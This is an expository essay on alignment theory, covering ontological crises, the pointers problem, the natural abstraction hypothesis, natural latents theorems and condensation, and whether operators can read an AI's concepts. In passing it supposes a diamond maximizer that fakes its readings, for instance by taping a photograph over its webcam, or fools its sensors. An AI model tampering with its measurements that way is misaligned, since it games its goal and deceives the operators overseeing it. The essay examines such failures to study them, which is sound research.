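A machine that only catalogued diamonds could use any of these meanings for years without a serious mistake. But a maximizer looks for the easiest way to get a high score. If faking a reading is easier than making a diamond, it will fake the reading, and then the difference between the meanings matters. More data of the same kind would not help, because the programmers need examples of tampering or of carbon-14, and they have to think of the difference before they can collect them.

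People may have no ready answer when asked whether a concept covers a newly discovered case. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12 but is heavier and slowly decays. People who had never heard of neutrons could not have intended to include it in their concept of carbon or leave it out. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning a being we should care about a great deal. Any description of persons as brains with certain parts and abilities will include or exclude chimpanzees, so anyone who redraws the concept this way also makes a moral decision.

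Asking the programmers is sensible, but the AI must be able to identify them in its new model. If its instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, it has to work out what "programmers" refers to before it can ask them anything.

One commenter on Arbital's page objected that the toy example creates the difficulty. The commenter argued that nobody would write a serious AI's goal by hand in terms of its data structures, and that an AI that had learned from experience what a programmer is would adjust the concept in the same way when its model of physics changed. This seems right about hand-written goals, and it fits neural networks, which learn their own concepts. The objection is weaker against the table above, because experience in which all three meanings agree cannot teach a network which one people had in mind. The commenter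 accepted that getting an agent to care about the real world at all is a genuine problem.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent has to translate its own goal after its world model changes. When an AI helps a person, translation is needed from the start, because the two have different world models. Wentworth (2020) argued in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are mostly a function of latent variables in human models. Somebody can want strangers to be happy without ever meeting them or learning whether they are. He cares about their happiness, not his own estimate of it, although "their happiness" is a variable in his model that he never observes.

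To help a person whose values depend on a variable in his world model, the AI needs to know what that variable refers to in the world, if anything. If the AI adopts his model, it inherits his errors and predicts badly. The AI's own model is better but may not contain the variable, which would leave his values undefined. Wentworth considered this problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

In his example, an AI asks a person to rank several possible worlds from pictures. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person gives a low rank to the few worlds whose pictures show mass graves but doesn't notice the killing in the others. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news. Watching the person's behavior would not correct this, because their choices are based on their estimates and give no evidence of how much they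 care about people whom those choices never affect.

A variable can also be useful without standing for any single thing. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, used the example of depression, which we talk about as one hidden condition behind many symptoms. Many psychologists think it is instead a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that models each problem separately may have no variable for depression, but it still should not settle for convincing people that depression has gone. Demski doubted that a good translation always exists between human concepts and an AI's model. He proposed that the AI use models that people have reason to believe track what they care about. For example, a patient can trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of his depression over his own, even if he could not understand the psychiatrist's theory.

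That is a reasonable standard, but the patient's trust rests on a training system, a record of cures and a profession that checks its members. We would need other grounds for placing the same trust in an AI that thinks in unfamiliar concepts.

### How animals and humans manage

Animals face a similar problem. They have to find sugar and fat without a theory of chemistry, and they do so with tongues and noses, which respond to the substances themselves. A picture of food easily fools the eye, but chemists took a long time to find a convincing substitute for sugar. An AI might likewise recognise diamond with instruments that a photograph cannot fool.

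Better sensors make cheating harder, and that may be enough for a machine of limited ability. But a more capable machine could still fool them, much as artificial sweeteners satisfy the taste for sugar while supplying almost none of the energy that made the taste useful. People didn't make these sweeteners until chemists were skilled enough. A diamond maximizer would be very skilled at chemistry, so it could make something other than diamond that its sensors register as diamond.

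Humans are a better precedent because they do change ontologies. People learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles and still enjoyed warm rooms. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* generalizes this into a rule that if something we value turns out to consist of certain parts, we should by default value those parts in that arrangement just as much. The rule works well when the old concept closely matches the new description, but it gives less guidance to someone who has always valued "heat" and then discovers that the heat of a chili pepper and the heat of a fireplace are unrelated.

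The rule also requires something in the new world model that corresponds to the old concept. Demski imagines people who justify honesty and diligence by the wishes of their ancestors' ghosts, and then learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep their values and drop the explanation, or drop every value the ghosts supported. They might also try to work out which of those values they would have come to hold anyway. They would want time and help to decide, and would not trust their first reaction.

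Human experience shows that a mind can change its ontology and keep most of its values, but not how it does so. De Blanc suggested studying how people do it. The human record also looks better than it should, because people judge their own revisions of a concept, and whatever they end up valuing tends to look right to them. An AI's revision has to satisfy its operators, who did not take part in it.

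### Reference and readability

Most of this work is about making a goal refer to the right thing in the world, whereas conceptual legibility requires that operators be able to read the machine's thoughts. A machine can have either property without the other.

Whether a goal refers to the right thing is a separate question from whether humans can read it. A diamond maximizer's goal could be a weighted sum of 500 internal variables that rises and falls with the true amount of diamond, even when someone tampers with the instruments and after every revision of the AI's physics. An operator who inspected those variables would still learn nothing. Another machine could think only in everyday concepts and have the goal "make the webcam show diamonds". Its operators could read every step of its reasoning, including the decision to tape a photograph over the lens, but the goal would be wrong because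 it refers to the webcam's image instead of to diamond.

The legible machine is better if people can still correct it, because they can see the fault before the machine acts on it. With the other machine, they have to rely on somebody having got the goal right, which they cannot check. This is a good reason to include legibility in a list about corrigibility. Legibility also lowers the standard for how accurately the machine's concepts must refer to things in the world, since a machine with a small task and readable plans can do useful work with an imperfect concept of water.

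Even a readable model leaves a smaller problem of reference, because a part labelled "diamond" may not respond as the operators' concept would. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a test written for people is a valid test of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise, good answers may give only an illusion of understanding. A few correct uses of a word are decent evidence that two people share a concept, because we know roughly how people go wrong, but we know much less about how machines do.

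Labels can also go out of date. As de Blanc observed, programmers normally understand an ontology they designed, but not necessarily one that the agent learned. According to Arbital, if a limited system changes slowly, or its updates mostly leave certain levels of the model alone, programmers might be able to read through each change and reconnect the concepts by hand. With larger or faster changes, they would need a reporter trained to find the concept for them, or some reason, such as the natural abstraction hypothesis, to expect that a capable system will keep "diamond" as a unit because it is useful for prediction.

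## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its critics

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different minds would learn, because it carries the information that matters elsewhere. If "diamond" is one, operators have a fair chance of finding it again after an AI revises its physics. Wentworth (2021) set out a plan to test this idea in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, where he divided it into three claims:

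- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Each claim could fail without the others. The world might be easy to summarise even if each kind of mind used different summaries, or machines might converge on summaries that no person uses. Wentworth considers abstractability and human-compatibility empirical questions, and hopes to prove at least part of convergence. To test the claims, he wanted to simulate realistic systems in detail, count how many numbers matter at a distance, and check whether people recognise them. He would then train networks on simulated worlds with known abstractions and look for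 those abstractions inside the networks. In a short summary for the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, he claims only that "most" human concepts are natural abstractions.

Wentworth put at least 85 percent on the hypothesis being true and the things people care about being natural abstractions, up from an earlier 70 percent. He gave the new figure when correcting another researcher's summary, which had reported the earlier one as his probability that AI systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. He was less certain that human values themselves are natural abstractions. Two cultures may share the concept of liberty, for instance, but disagree about how much of it to give up for safety, and his figure covers only whether an AI would have the concept.

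### Information at a distance

In a closed box of perfectly elastic balls, the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, but collisions scramble everything else. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Wentworth estimates that each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. If errors in position grew as fast, an error of a nanometre would become about a metre after thirty collisions, because 2 to the power of 30 is about a billion. Little besides energy, number and volume therefore helps predict the state of the gas much later.

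Nate Soares reviewed Wentworth's work critically in 2023 but shared the hope behind it. He imagined predicting the velocity of one particular particle after a long time. Someone who knew the starting state exactly and had enough computing power could calculate the answer. Everyone else, including a superintelligence, would arrive at the same probability distribution, which depends on the average energy. Someone somewhat smarter than a physicist therefore wouldn't find a better concept to replace energy.

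The summary of a tree is larger. Someone across a field may care about its height and whether it is alive, while the flutter of one leaf has almost no effect at that distance. Information hidden inside the tree can also be relevant far away. Wentworth's example is the DNA sequence of a species, which one tree mostly shares with thousands of others in distant forests. If only one tree were left on Earth, much of its sequence would not help predict anything far away and would no longer be a natural abstraction.

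Nobody can keep a whole genome in mind, but biologists could refer to genomes and reason about them long before they could read them. "The DNA of an oak" is a short description of a very large summary, and operators could find such a description useful without knowing everything it refers to.

### The telephone theorem

To make "far away" precise, Wentworth treats the world as a network of causes and draws nested boundaries around the object. Whatever happens inside a boundary can affect the outside only by passing through it. Let X_0 be the original state and X_1, X_2 and so on the states of successive boundaries. The telephone theorem, which he published in 2021, states that there are summaries f_1, f_2 and so on such that

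P(X_0 given X_t) = P(X_0 given f_t(X_t)) for every t

f_t(X_t) − f_{t+1}(X_{t+1}) → 0 as t grows

According to the first line, each summary keeps everything its boundary can reveal about the original state. According to the second, the chance of a noticeable difference between neighbouring summaries shrinks toward zero. Information that survives over a long distance therefore travels almost without error after some point.

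The proof tracks how many bits of information each boundary carries about the original state, X_0. This number can't rise along the chain, because each boundary gets its information about X_0 only through the one before, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has, X_{t+1} keeps almost all the information that X_t carries about X_0, so the two give nearly the same prediction of X_0. Those predictions serve as the summaries.

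In a version of the party game that gives the theorem its name, players whisper two yes-or-no answers down a line. Each player always repeats the first answer correctly but has a 10% chance of reversing the second. After n players, the second answer is correct with probability (1 + 0.8^n)/2.

| Players | Chance the second answer is correct | Bits left from the second answer | Bits left in total |
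|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001 | 1.00 |

The theorem does not show that the surviving information is small. If each player handed on a perfect photocopy of a book, the whole book would survive. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made this point in a long 2023 review of the research, because Wentworth had said it was basically proven that small summaries exist. He conceded that he had been overexcited, and that intuitions from physics had led him to assume that information passed on perfectly must be small. The theorem also isn't about minds, so convergence and human-compatibility need other support.

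### From shared concepts to readable plans

The hypothesis matters for conceptual legibility because of an argument that people rarely write out in full:

1. The world abstracts well.
2. Different capable minds learn roughly the same summaries.
3. Those summaries are the concepts people use.
4. An AI stores each shared concept in a form its operators can find.
5. The dangerous parts of its plans are made of shared concepts.
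6. So the operators can find the dangerous parts and describe them briefly in their own concepts.

Wentworth's three claims supply only the first three premises. They imply that the dictionary between the machine's concepts and the operators' is short, at least for shared concepts, but not that anyone can find it or that it covers what the operators most need to read.

### Does the world abstract well?

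Ordinary science is good evidence that the natural abstraction hypothesis often holds. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled, including the phase of the moon, but experimenters get a consistent speed by controlling perhaps a dozen. One early commenter replied that the social sciences are an exception, and that human values and corrigibility seem to belong with them.

Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the telephone theorem describes a limit at infinite distance, while useful concepts belong to the middle range. For example, the speed of a gear matters to a person standing a few feet away, but noise erases information about it, and about nearly everything else people care about, before it reaches another galaxy. Soares had the same complaint about a related theorem on information that many parts of a system share. The theorem required infinitely many variables, but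 he wanted to understand concepts like windows, and there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that finite systems had proved harder than he expected. He has since tried a different approach with natural latents, the subject of his 2025 theorems.

Another difficulty is that the summaries depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both at +1 or both at −1. Their positions share information, because one can infer either position from the other. But physicists could also describe the particles by their centre of mass, which is +1 or −1, and the distance between them, which is always 0. These two numbers share no information. Wentworth answered that physics is local, so a sensible description should not mix distant parts of space. The reviewers doubted that this rules out enough descriptions, since centres of mass are sensible too.

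They also worried that nearly two years after Wentworth announced his plan, nobody had run a major experiment. He had made some simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full-time.

### Do different minds converge?

Wentworth's favourite evidence is that babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. He estimates that a learner without expectations would need about 2 to the power of a million examples, because there are so many ways to sort possible pictures into apples and non-apples. Babies must therefore expect words to refer to a much smaller set of candidates. This is strong evidence that people share such expectations, but weaker evidence that machines would share them too, because babies all have human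 brains.

Convergence also requires the candidate concepts to be distinct. A mind could track a gear's rotation speed and temperature, but it could instead track the speed multiplied by the square root of the temperature, or any of infinitely many other mixtures. Wentworth claims that minds settle on a roughly discrete set of concepts, which includes speed and temperature but not the mixtures. If he is right, an operator who has roughly identified a machine's concept has probably identified it exactly. Soares, however, expected that a definition loose enough to include everyday objects such as windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used.

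Concepts that depend on the observer are a hard case for the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a conversation with Wentworth, Soto (2024) argued in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* that pressure is useful to us because we care about large-scale patterns. Somebody who cared about the position of one particle would want a different summary. Wentworth replied that even this person could do no better than pressure, temperature and volume, because chaos destroys more detailed information. But he agreed that this depends on what the observer can measure. A being that could measure every particle precisely enough could use other summaries.

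He did not think this would matter much in practice, because a generally intelligent agent can build new instruments and learn new concepts when it needs them. If an AI developed a goal about patterns of molecules, he expected to understand the patterns once he paid attention to them. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments. The reply also makes the hypothesis less useful to operators, because they may be able to learn the machine's concepts, but conceptual legibility requires concepts close to those they already have.

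*Abstractions are not Natural*, a later essay, discusses many of the same issues. In a related exchange, one critic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if examples of systems that have not converged do not. The question is fair as long as nobody has specified which minds the hypothesis covers. Wentworth said in the AXRP interview that his mathematics did not yet address this.

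### Are they human concepts?

People once classed whales as fish and now class them as mammals, and Filan asked whether this shows that they had missed the natural category. Wentworth answered that whales lie near the edge of both groups. "Fish" better predicts the shape of a whale's body, and "mammal" its genes and metabolism. He thought the sign of a word with no natural abstraction behind it would instead be that people who used it kept confusing one another.

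By that test, some culture-bound concepts do badly. Traditional Polynesian navigators sail between two islands by imagining a third, which may not exist, and following its position against the stars. One commenter on Wentworth's plan recounted that some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, and that the navigators found the anthropologists' maps just as baffling. The commenter concluded that concepts depend heavily on the task and the tools. Yet outsiders eventually worked out what the third island was for, which suggests that a mind can learn a concept it would not have formed by itself. However, this took patient study, and the outsiders were studying other humans rather than an AI.

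Law is a harder example, because there may be no natural boundary to discover. American landowners traditionally owned the space above their land without limit, until aeroplanes made this impractical and the law changed. An AI could predict how courts use "his land", but it would have to learn the boundary from people, since studying land and air would not reveal it. Wentworth regards differences between cultures as the main reason to doubt that human values are natural abstractions.

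His framework also fails on concepts that seem as natural as any other. It relies on probabilities and on information travelling through the physical world, and he admitted to Filan that it does not handle mathematical abstractions such as groups at all. The number three raises a similar problem. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three things, but inspecting the rug alone would not reveal that there are three.

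### Could operators find them?

Suppose a network does represent whether the cauldron is full. It might use twenty numbers, each 0 or 1, where an odd number of ones means "full" and an even number means "not full". If the patterns are otherwise random, you can't infer anything about the answer from any nineteen of the numbers, and a linear probe on all twenty does only a little better than guessing. A later layer can still recover the answer and use it. The network shares the concept with humans, but an operator using a linear probe, the standard tool, would probably conclude that the concept is missing.

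Chan, Lang and Jenner raised the general problem that a message and its encrypted copy are equivalent under Wentworth's theorems, which measure how much information one thing carries about another. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had recently been working mainly on this problem. He had already told Filan that a system could in principle encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and still behave optimally.

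He does not expect trained systems to do this. Training and evolution tend to favour solutions that still work when the data change slightly, or that many neighbouring settings of the weights can produce, and he expects both tendencies to favour natural abstractions. Filan mentioned that networks can memorise random images with random labels, but take longer to do so than to learn from real pictures. So unnatural patterns do seem harder to learn, but researchers still have to measure real networks to find out how they store the natural ones.

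### Do dangerous plans use shared concepts?

In 2024 Wentworth published a post on how his picture of AI differs from Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected human concepts about actions and what they make possible to match an AI's concepts less well, and reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals, to match worst. One example was "easy to understand". People call a proof easy because it takes them little effort, but "easiness isn't in the environment", and an AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead classify problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He allowed that "easy to understand" is general enough that an AI might have a matching concept after all.

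This was milder than his position in *AGI Ruin*, where he had called an AI's thoughts alien "on a staggering scale". It is still a serious objection, because he counts corrigibility and human values among the reflective concepts. The example also matters for legibility, because a system needs some version of that concept if it is supposed to make its own thoughts easy for operators to understand, but not if its designers chose legible concepts for it.

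Wentworth replied about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally as people do, but thought it might still have the concept as part of its model of people. Designers could then find the concept and use it, provided they didn't expect the AI to care about it. He wanted to use advanced AI first for science and engineering, which he thought should need few reflective concepts. He also suggested that corrigibility may not be a reflective concept. Yudkowsky had approached it by asking how an AI that knew it was prone to errors would want an AI it built to behave. Wentworth thought someone might be able to describe that behaviour directly, without the thought experiment.

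The first reply helps more with translation than with legibility, because legibility concerns the concepts a machine plans with, not those it attributes to people. The appeal to engineering avoids many questions about values, but engineering plans are full of actions, and Yudkowsky expected the match between human and machine concepts to worsen for actions even without any reflection. The suggestion about corrigibility might make a safe system easier to specify, but would not by itself make that system's plans readable.

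The harm in a dangerous plan will often involve things people can name, such as a burnt workshop, but it is less certain that the methods will. Suppose a machine puts locked doors, tired guards and faulty programs into one category because the same search procedure gets past all of them. To people, this category is a disjunction, a list of unrelated things joined by "or". If the list has 200 entries of two everyday concepts each, at 24 bits per entry, it takes 4,800 bits to describe, although every entry is easy to read. The hypothesis gives us no reason to expect people to share this category if it is useful only to a mind with that procedure. An operator could label it "things this procedure works on", but to know what it covers he would have to study the procedure, which is part of the machine and not of the world they share.

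## Natural latents, or when one mind's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth had hoped to prove at least part of the convergence claim, and four years after announcing his plan, he published a proof for a limited case. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be certain that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts without knowing anything about them. A concept is a function of others if its value can in principle be worked out from theirs. For example, whether the cauldron is full is a function of the water level and the height of the rim.

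### All and only the shared information

Suppose someone draws green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. A friend copies only the green lines onto a second sheet and adds his own purple lines. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction from 2024, uses the green lines as its first example of a natural latent, because they contain "all and only" the information that one picture carries about the other.

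The exact definition involves two observables, X1 and X2, which here are the finished pictures. It also involves two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain the observables with latent variables of their own. Wentworth and Lorell use three conditions:

- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob give every combination of X1 and X2 the same probability.
- **Mediation:** once we know the latent L, X1 tells us nothing more about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 given L) = P(X1 given L) · P(X2 given L).
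- **Redundancy:** we can work out L from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone. In symbols, H(L given X1) ≤ ε and H(L given X2) ≤ ε.

H is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits still needed to determine L after seeing one observable. The tolerance ε is zero in the exact case. Mediation can also hold approximately, and its error is the average number of bits that X1 still provides about X2 once we know L.

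A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The whole first picture mediates, because knowing it leaves nothing in it unknown, but it isn't redundant, because its purple lines don't appear on the second sheet. One green line out of many is redundant but doesn't mediate. Only the full set of green lines satisfies both conditions. Temperature is approximately a natural latent over well-separated parts of a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. A thermometer gives the same reading in any part, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one part provide almost no information about those in another.

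### The two theorems

Theorem 1 concerns two different latents over the same observables. Suppose M mediates between X1 and X2 with error ε_med, and R is redundant with error at most ε_red. Then

H(R given M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

So anyone who knows the mediator M can work out R, up to a small remainder. In the simplest case, where both errors are zero, R can be calculated from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. X1 and X2 are independent given M, so the two calculations must be independent given M as well. Both give R, so R is independent of itself given M. This is possible only if R no longer varies once M is known, which means that M determines R.

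Theorem 2 gives the condition for guaranteed translation. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables, and each has a latent that mediates between those observables. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" half is Theorem 1, with Bob's latent as M and Alice's as R. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell note that Bob may use X1 as his latent, because X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob may also use X2, so Alice's latent must be a function of X2 as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

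If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other. For example, if the pressure and density of the same gas can change as well as its temperature, one agent might track temperature and pressure while another tracks pressure and density. Their natural latents over the parts of the gas are equivalent, because either agent can use the ideal gas law to calculate the quantity it doesn't track.

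### A coin with an unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell use a coin of unknown bias to illustrate the size of the errors. Carol treats every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The flips are independent once we know the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches and ε_med is 0. The majority result is approximately redundant, because both batches usually have the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. We can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from a batch of 1,000 flips, so the doubtful range is about 0.47 to 0.53, or 6 percent of the possible biases. In that range, someone who has seen the second batch still has up to one bit of doubt about the majority in the first. This suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits, and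 the exact calculation gives 0.058. By Theorem 1, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of doubt about the majority.

The majority isn't a natural latent. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time and one that lands heads 90 percent both give a majority of heads, so the batches still carry information about each other after we know the majority. Theorem 1 applies anyway, because it requires only that R be redundant.

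### When no natural latent exists

Suppose a float in the cauldron gives a report X1 and a scale under the cauldron gives a report X2, each either "full" or "not full". Each is "full" half the time, and the two agree 90 percent of the time. The table gives the errors, in bits, of three possible latents.

| Latent | Mediation error | Largest redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| a constant, which never varies | 0.531 | 0 |
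| the float's report | 0 | 0.469 |
| a hidden bit that each device reports wrongly 5.3% of the time | 0 | 0.298 |

The scale leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the float, the entropy of an event with a 10 percent chance. The two reports share the other 0.531 bits, and a constant explains none of that shared information. The hidden bit does better than the float but is still far from being a natural latent.

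No exact natural latent exists in this case. It would have to be computable from the float's report alone and from the scale's report alone, with the same result each time. But all four combinations of reports sometimes occur, so the result must be a constant, and conditioning on a constant does not make the two reports independent.

Suppose an AI uses "full" to mean what the float reports, while its operators use it to mean what the scale reports. Both concepts mediate, and both sides predict the devices equally well. But one time in ten, a statement that is true in the AI's sense is false in the operators' sense, and the operators can't correct it from anything else they know about the two devices.

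More evidence can produce a natural latent where there was none. According to *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent, because it would have to be recoverable from a single flip, and one flip gives little information about the bias. With 1,000 flips split into two halves, each treated as one observable, each half gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. Grouping the flips this way is better than treating them as 1,000 separate observables, because the proven error bound grows with the number of observables.

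A concept is therefore more likely to translate if it leaves many traces in the world. Even laws do well by this standard, according to the same introduction, because many judges, police officers and citizens follow the same law, and an alien could learn it by modelling any large group of them. A private intention is much less likely to translate, because it may leave no trace until somebody acts on it. Unfortunately, operators would like to find private intentions in a machine.

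### Translatable does not mean short

To apply Theorem 2 to conceptual legibility, we can put the AI in Alice's role and its operators in Bob's. If the AI thinks only in natural latents and the theorem's other conditions hold, each of its concepts is a function of the operators' concepts. The designers can check redundancy from the AI's concept and the observables alone, so they don't have to know how the operators think. This would help with Harms's worry that a legible machine needs a model of human minds.

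But a function can be very long. Suppose an AI's concept depends on twenty yes-or-no concepts that its operators have. These have 2^20 combinations, or about a million, and the AI's concept may be true in some and false in others without any pattern. A table of the answers takes about a million bits, and most such tables can't be described much more briefly. The conditional entropy is still zero, because it measures the doubt that remains after applying the function, regardless of the function's length.

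A function can also be short to define but too hard to compute. Suppose the same 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, appears in two otherwise unrelated documents. The number is a natural latent over the documents, and so is the pair of primes, since each determines the other. If the operators think in terms of the number and the AI in terms of the primes, their concepts are equivalent under the theorem. It takes one sentence to define the primes in terms of the number, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer.

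A concept can therefore be translatable without having a short description. The operators might need years of work to understand the AI's concept, but they wouldn't need any new facts about the observables, because a natural latent contains no information that their own concepts lack.

The guarantee also ensures only that operators could in principle translate the AI's concepts into their own, not that the AI's concepts capture everything the operators care about. The reverse guarantee is that if "happy" is a natural latent in the operators' model, it is a function of the concepts of any AI that explains the same observables, whether or not the AI's own concepts are natural. Finding a human concept inside an existing network requires this reverse guarantee.

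The same argument can connect an AI's old world model to its new one. Alice is now the AI before it learns about protons, and Bob is the AI afterwards. If "diamond" was natural over two parts of the world, and the new physics predicts and explains those parts equally well, then diamond is a function of the new concepts and could be recovered from them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check which of their concepts will survive future theories.

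But concepts often change when predictions do, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) focuses on such changes. It treats a mind's experience as a string of symbols, and concepts as further strings that must fit with that string under a strict reversibility requirement. Ease of alignment across minds is one of its criteria for a good concept, but it also stresses that concepts split, merge and change their boundaries as people find explanations that predict more.

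### What else the theorem assumes

The agents must agree on how to divide the world into X1 and X2, and on the probabilities for those two observables only. Shared probabilities are a reasonable assumption for buckets and water, which an AI and its operators may predict about equally well. The assumption is less reasonable where the AI is most useful, because a system that predicts a new chemical process better than any chemist assigns different probabilities than the chemists do.

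Two minds may nearly agree about the world and still have concepts that don't translate. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with two files of a million bits each. The natural latent is the files' whole content if they are identical random copies, and empty if they are unrelated. Alice and Bob both consider these two cases possible, but Alice gives a probability of 2 to the power of −50 to the files being unrelated, and Bob gives the same probability to their being copies. By a standard measure, the average number of bits wasted by compressing data on the wrong assumptions, their beliefs are at most 50 bits apart in either direction, while their natural latents differ by a million bits.

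This seems less worrying than it looks from the numbers, because in ordinary terms Alice and Bob disagree completely about whether the files are copies, and either could settle the question by looking at both files. In the discussion of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one commenter doubted that two realistic agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. Another was not sure natural latents should survive small changes of belief at all. Still, anyone who applies the theorem to a real AI has to show that the remaining disagreement is harmless, and the published error bounds don't show this.

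The operators' concepts must also account for everything that links X1 and X2, which is a strong requirement for people. The people of a town might notice that an illness tends to strike neighbouring houses together but have no concept of a germ. From long experience, they might predict the pattern as well as an AI does, without any latent that explains it. The AI's concept of the germ could then be perfectly natural and still not be a function of their concepts. In the formula, the unexplained link counts as a mediation error on the operators' side, so the more people fail to explain, the more of the AI's concept may be missing from theirs.

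We also don't know whether a trained network reasons in natural latents, or which activations would store them. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument for expecting them. A natural latent is the smallest summary that still contains everything one observable reveals about the other, so it suits a system with limited memory. It is also the largest summary that a system can recover from either observable alone, which is useful when any single source might fail. But the theorem is about ideal agents with exact probabilities, and Wentworth and Lorell don't claim to have shown that training produces such agents.

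They have also studied latents that are not a function of the observables, such as the hidden bit behind the float and the scale. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, these stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for, because a researcher can search a dataset for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. If he finds them, the result in the title implies that he can also calculate a natural latent directly from the observables. The original proof contained an invalid step that they could not repair, and they published a new proof in August 2026. The two translation theorems do not depend on this result.

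Even where natural latents exist, a designer still has to pick the right one. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* observed that if "good" is a natural abstraction, so is "seems superficially good but is actually bad". A designer who searches a network for "good" might find a mixture of the two.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is motivated by a similar hope but addresses how a mind should organise many concepts at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk that keeps a set of notebooks. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The system is judged only by how much text the clerk fetches, and less is better.

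Suppose there are three buckets, with one question for each, such as "What is bucket 1 like?" All three were filled from the same well, which was either clean or muddy, and each bucket is independently large or small. That makes four bits in total, one for the well and one for each bucket's size. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch under three arrangements.

| Visitor asks about | A notebook for each bucket | Everything in one notebook | A shared notebook for the well | Least possible |
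|---|---|---|---|---|
| one bucket | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| two buckets | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The single notebook is perfectly compressed, but a visitor who asks about one bucket has to take everything. Separate notebooks repeat the fact about the well. With the shared notebook, a visitor takes as little as possible for any set of questions. Eisenstat calls this arrangement a perfect condensation. He proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must approximately correspond to each other. Another team that organised its notebooks efficiently would therefore also have a concept of the well.

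The well is also a natural latent, since any bucket reveals it and it explains everything the buckets have in common. The theories give different results if the same cooper made buckets 1 and 2 and put his mark on both. The three buckets then have no exact natural latent, because the well doesn't explain why the first two share a mark, and bucket 3 doesn't reveal the mark. A perfect condensation still exists, with an additional notebook tagged for buckets 1 and 2. Condensation also keeps notebooks for facts about only one bucket, which natural latents leave out.

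This is closer to what an operator needs, because he usually wants the answer to a particular question, not a summary of everything. But the theory counts only the text a clerk fetches, and assumes he can follow any instructions perfectly, however long they take. A short notebook could still require a million years of calculation, so the problem with the primes remains. The theory also requires both minds to start from the same list of questions.

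A perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. Suppose a lamp is on whenever exactly one of two switches is up, and both switches are equally likely to be up or down. Each of the three devices carries one bit, any two carry two bits, and all three together still carry only two. No pair shares any information, so a shared notebook can't reduce the number of bits needed to answer a question about two devices. But with three separate notebooks, a question about all three devices takes three bits when two would be enough.

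Demski also finds the rules of the information desk artificial. They require some visitors to ask several questions at once, because otherwise there would be no reason to share notebooks. If the clerk could decide what to fetch, and storage carried no penalty, the best arrangement would be to compress the answer to each question separately, with no shared concepts. Demski thinks that also penalising storage might produce a better theory. A sceptical commenter thought that mathematical theories for alignment tend to depend on questionable assumptions and ignore how much computation they require. Demski had made the second complaint himself, but he considers the correspondence theorem some evidence that different minds organise the same problem in similar ways.

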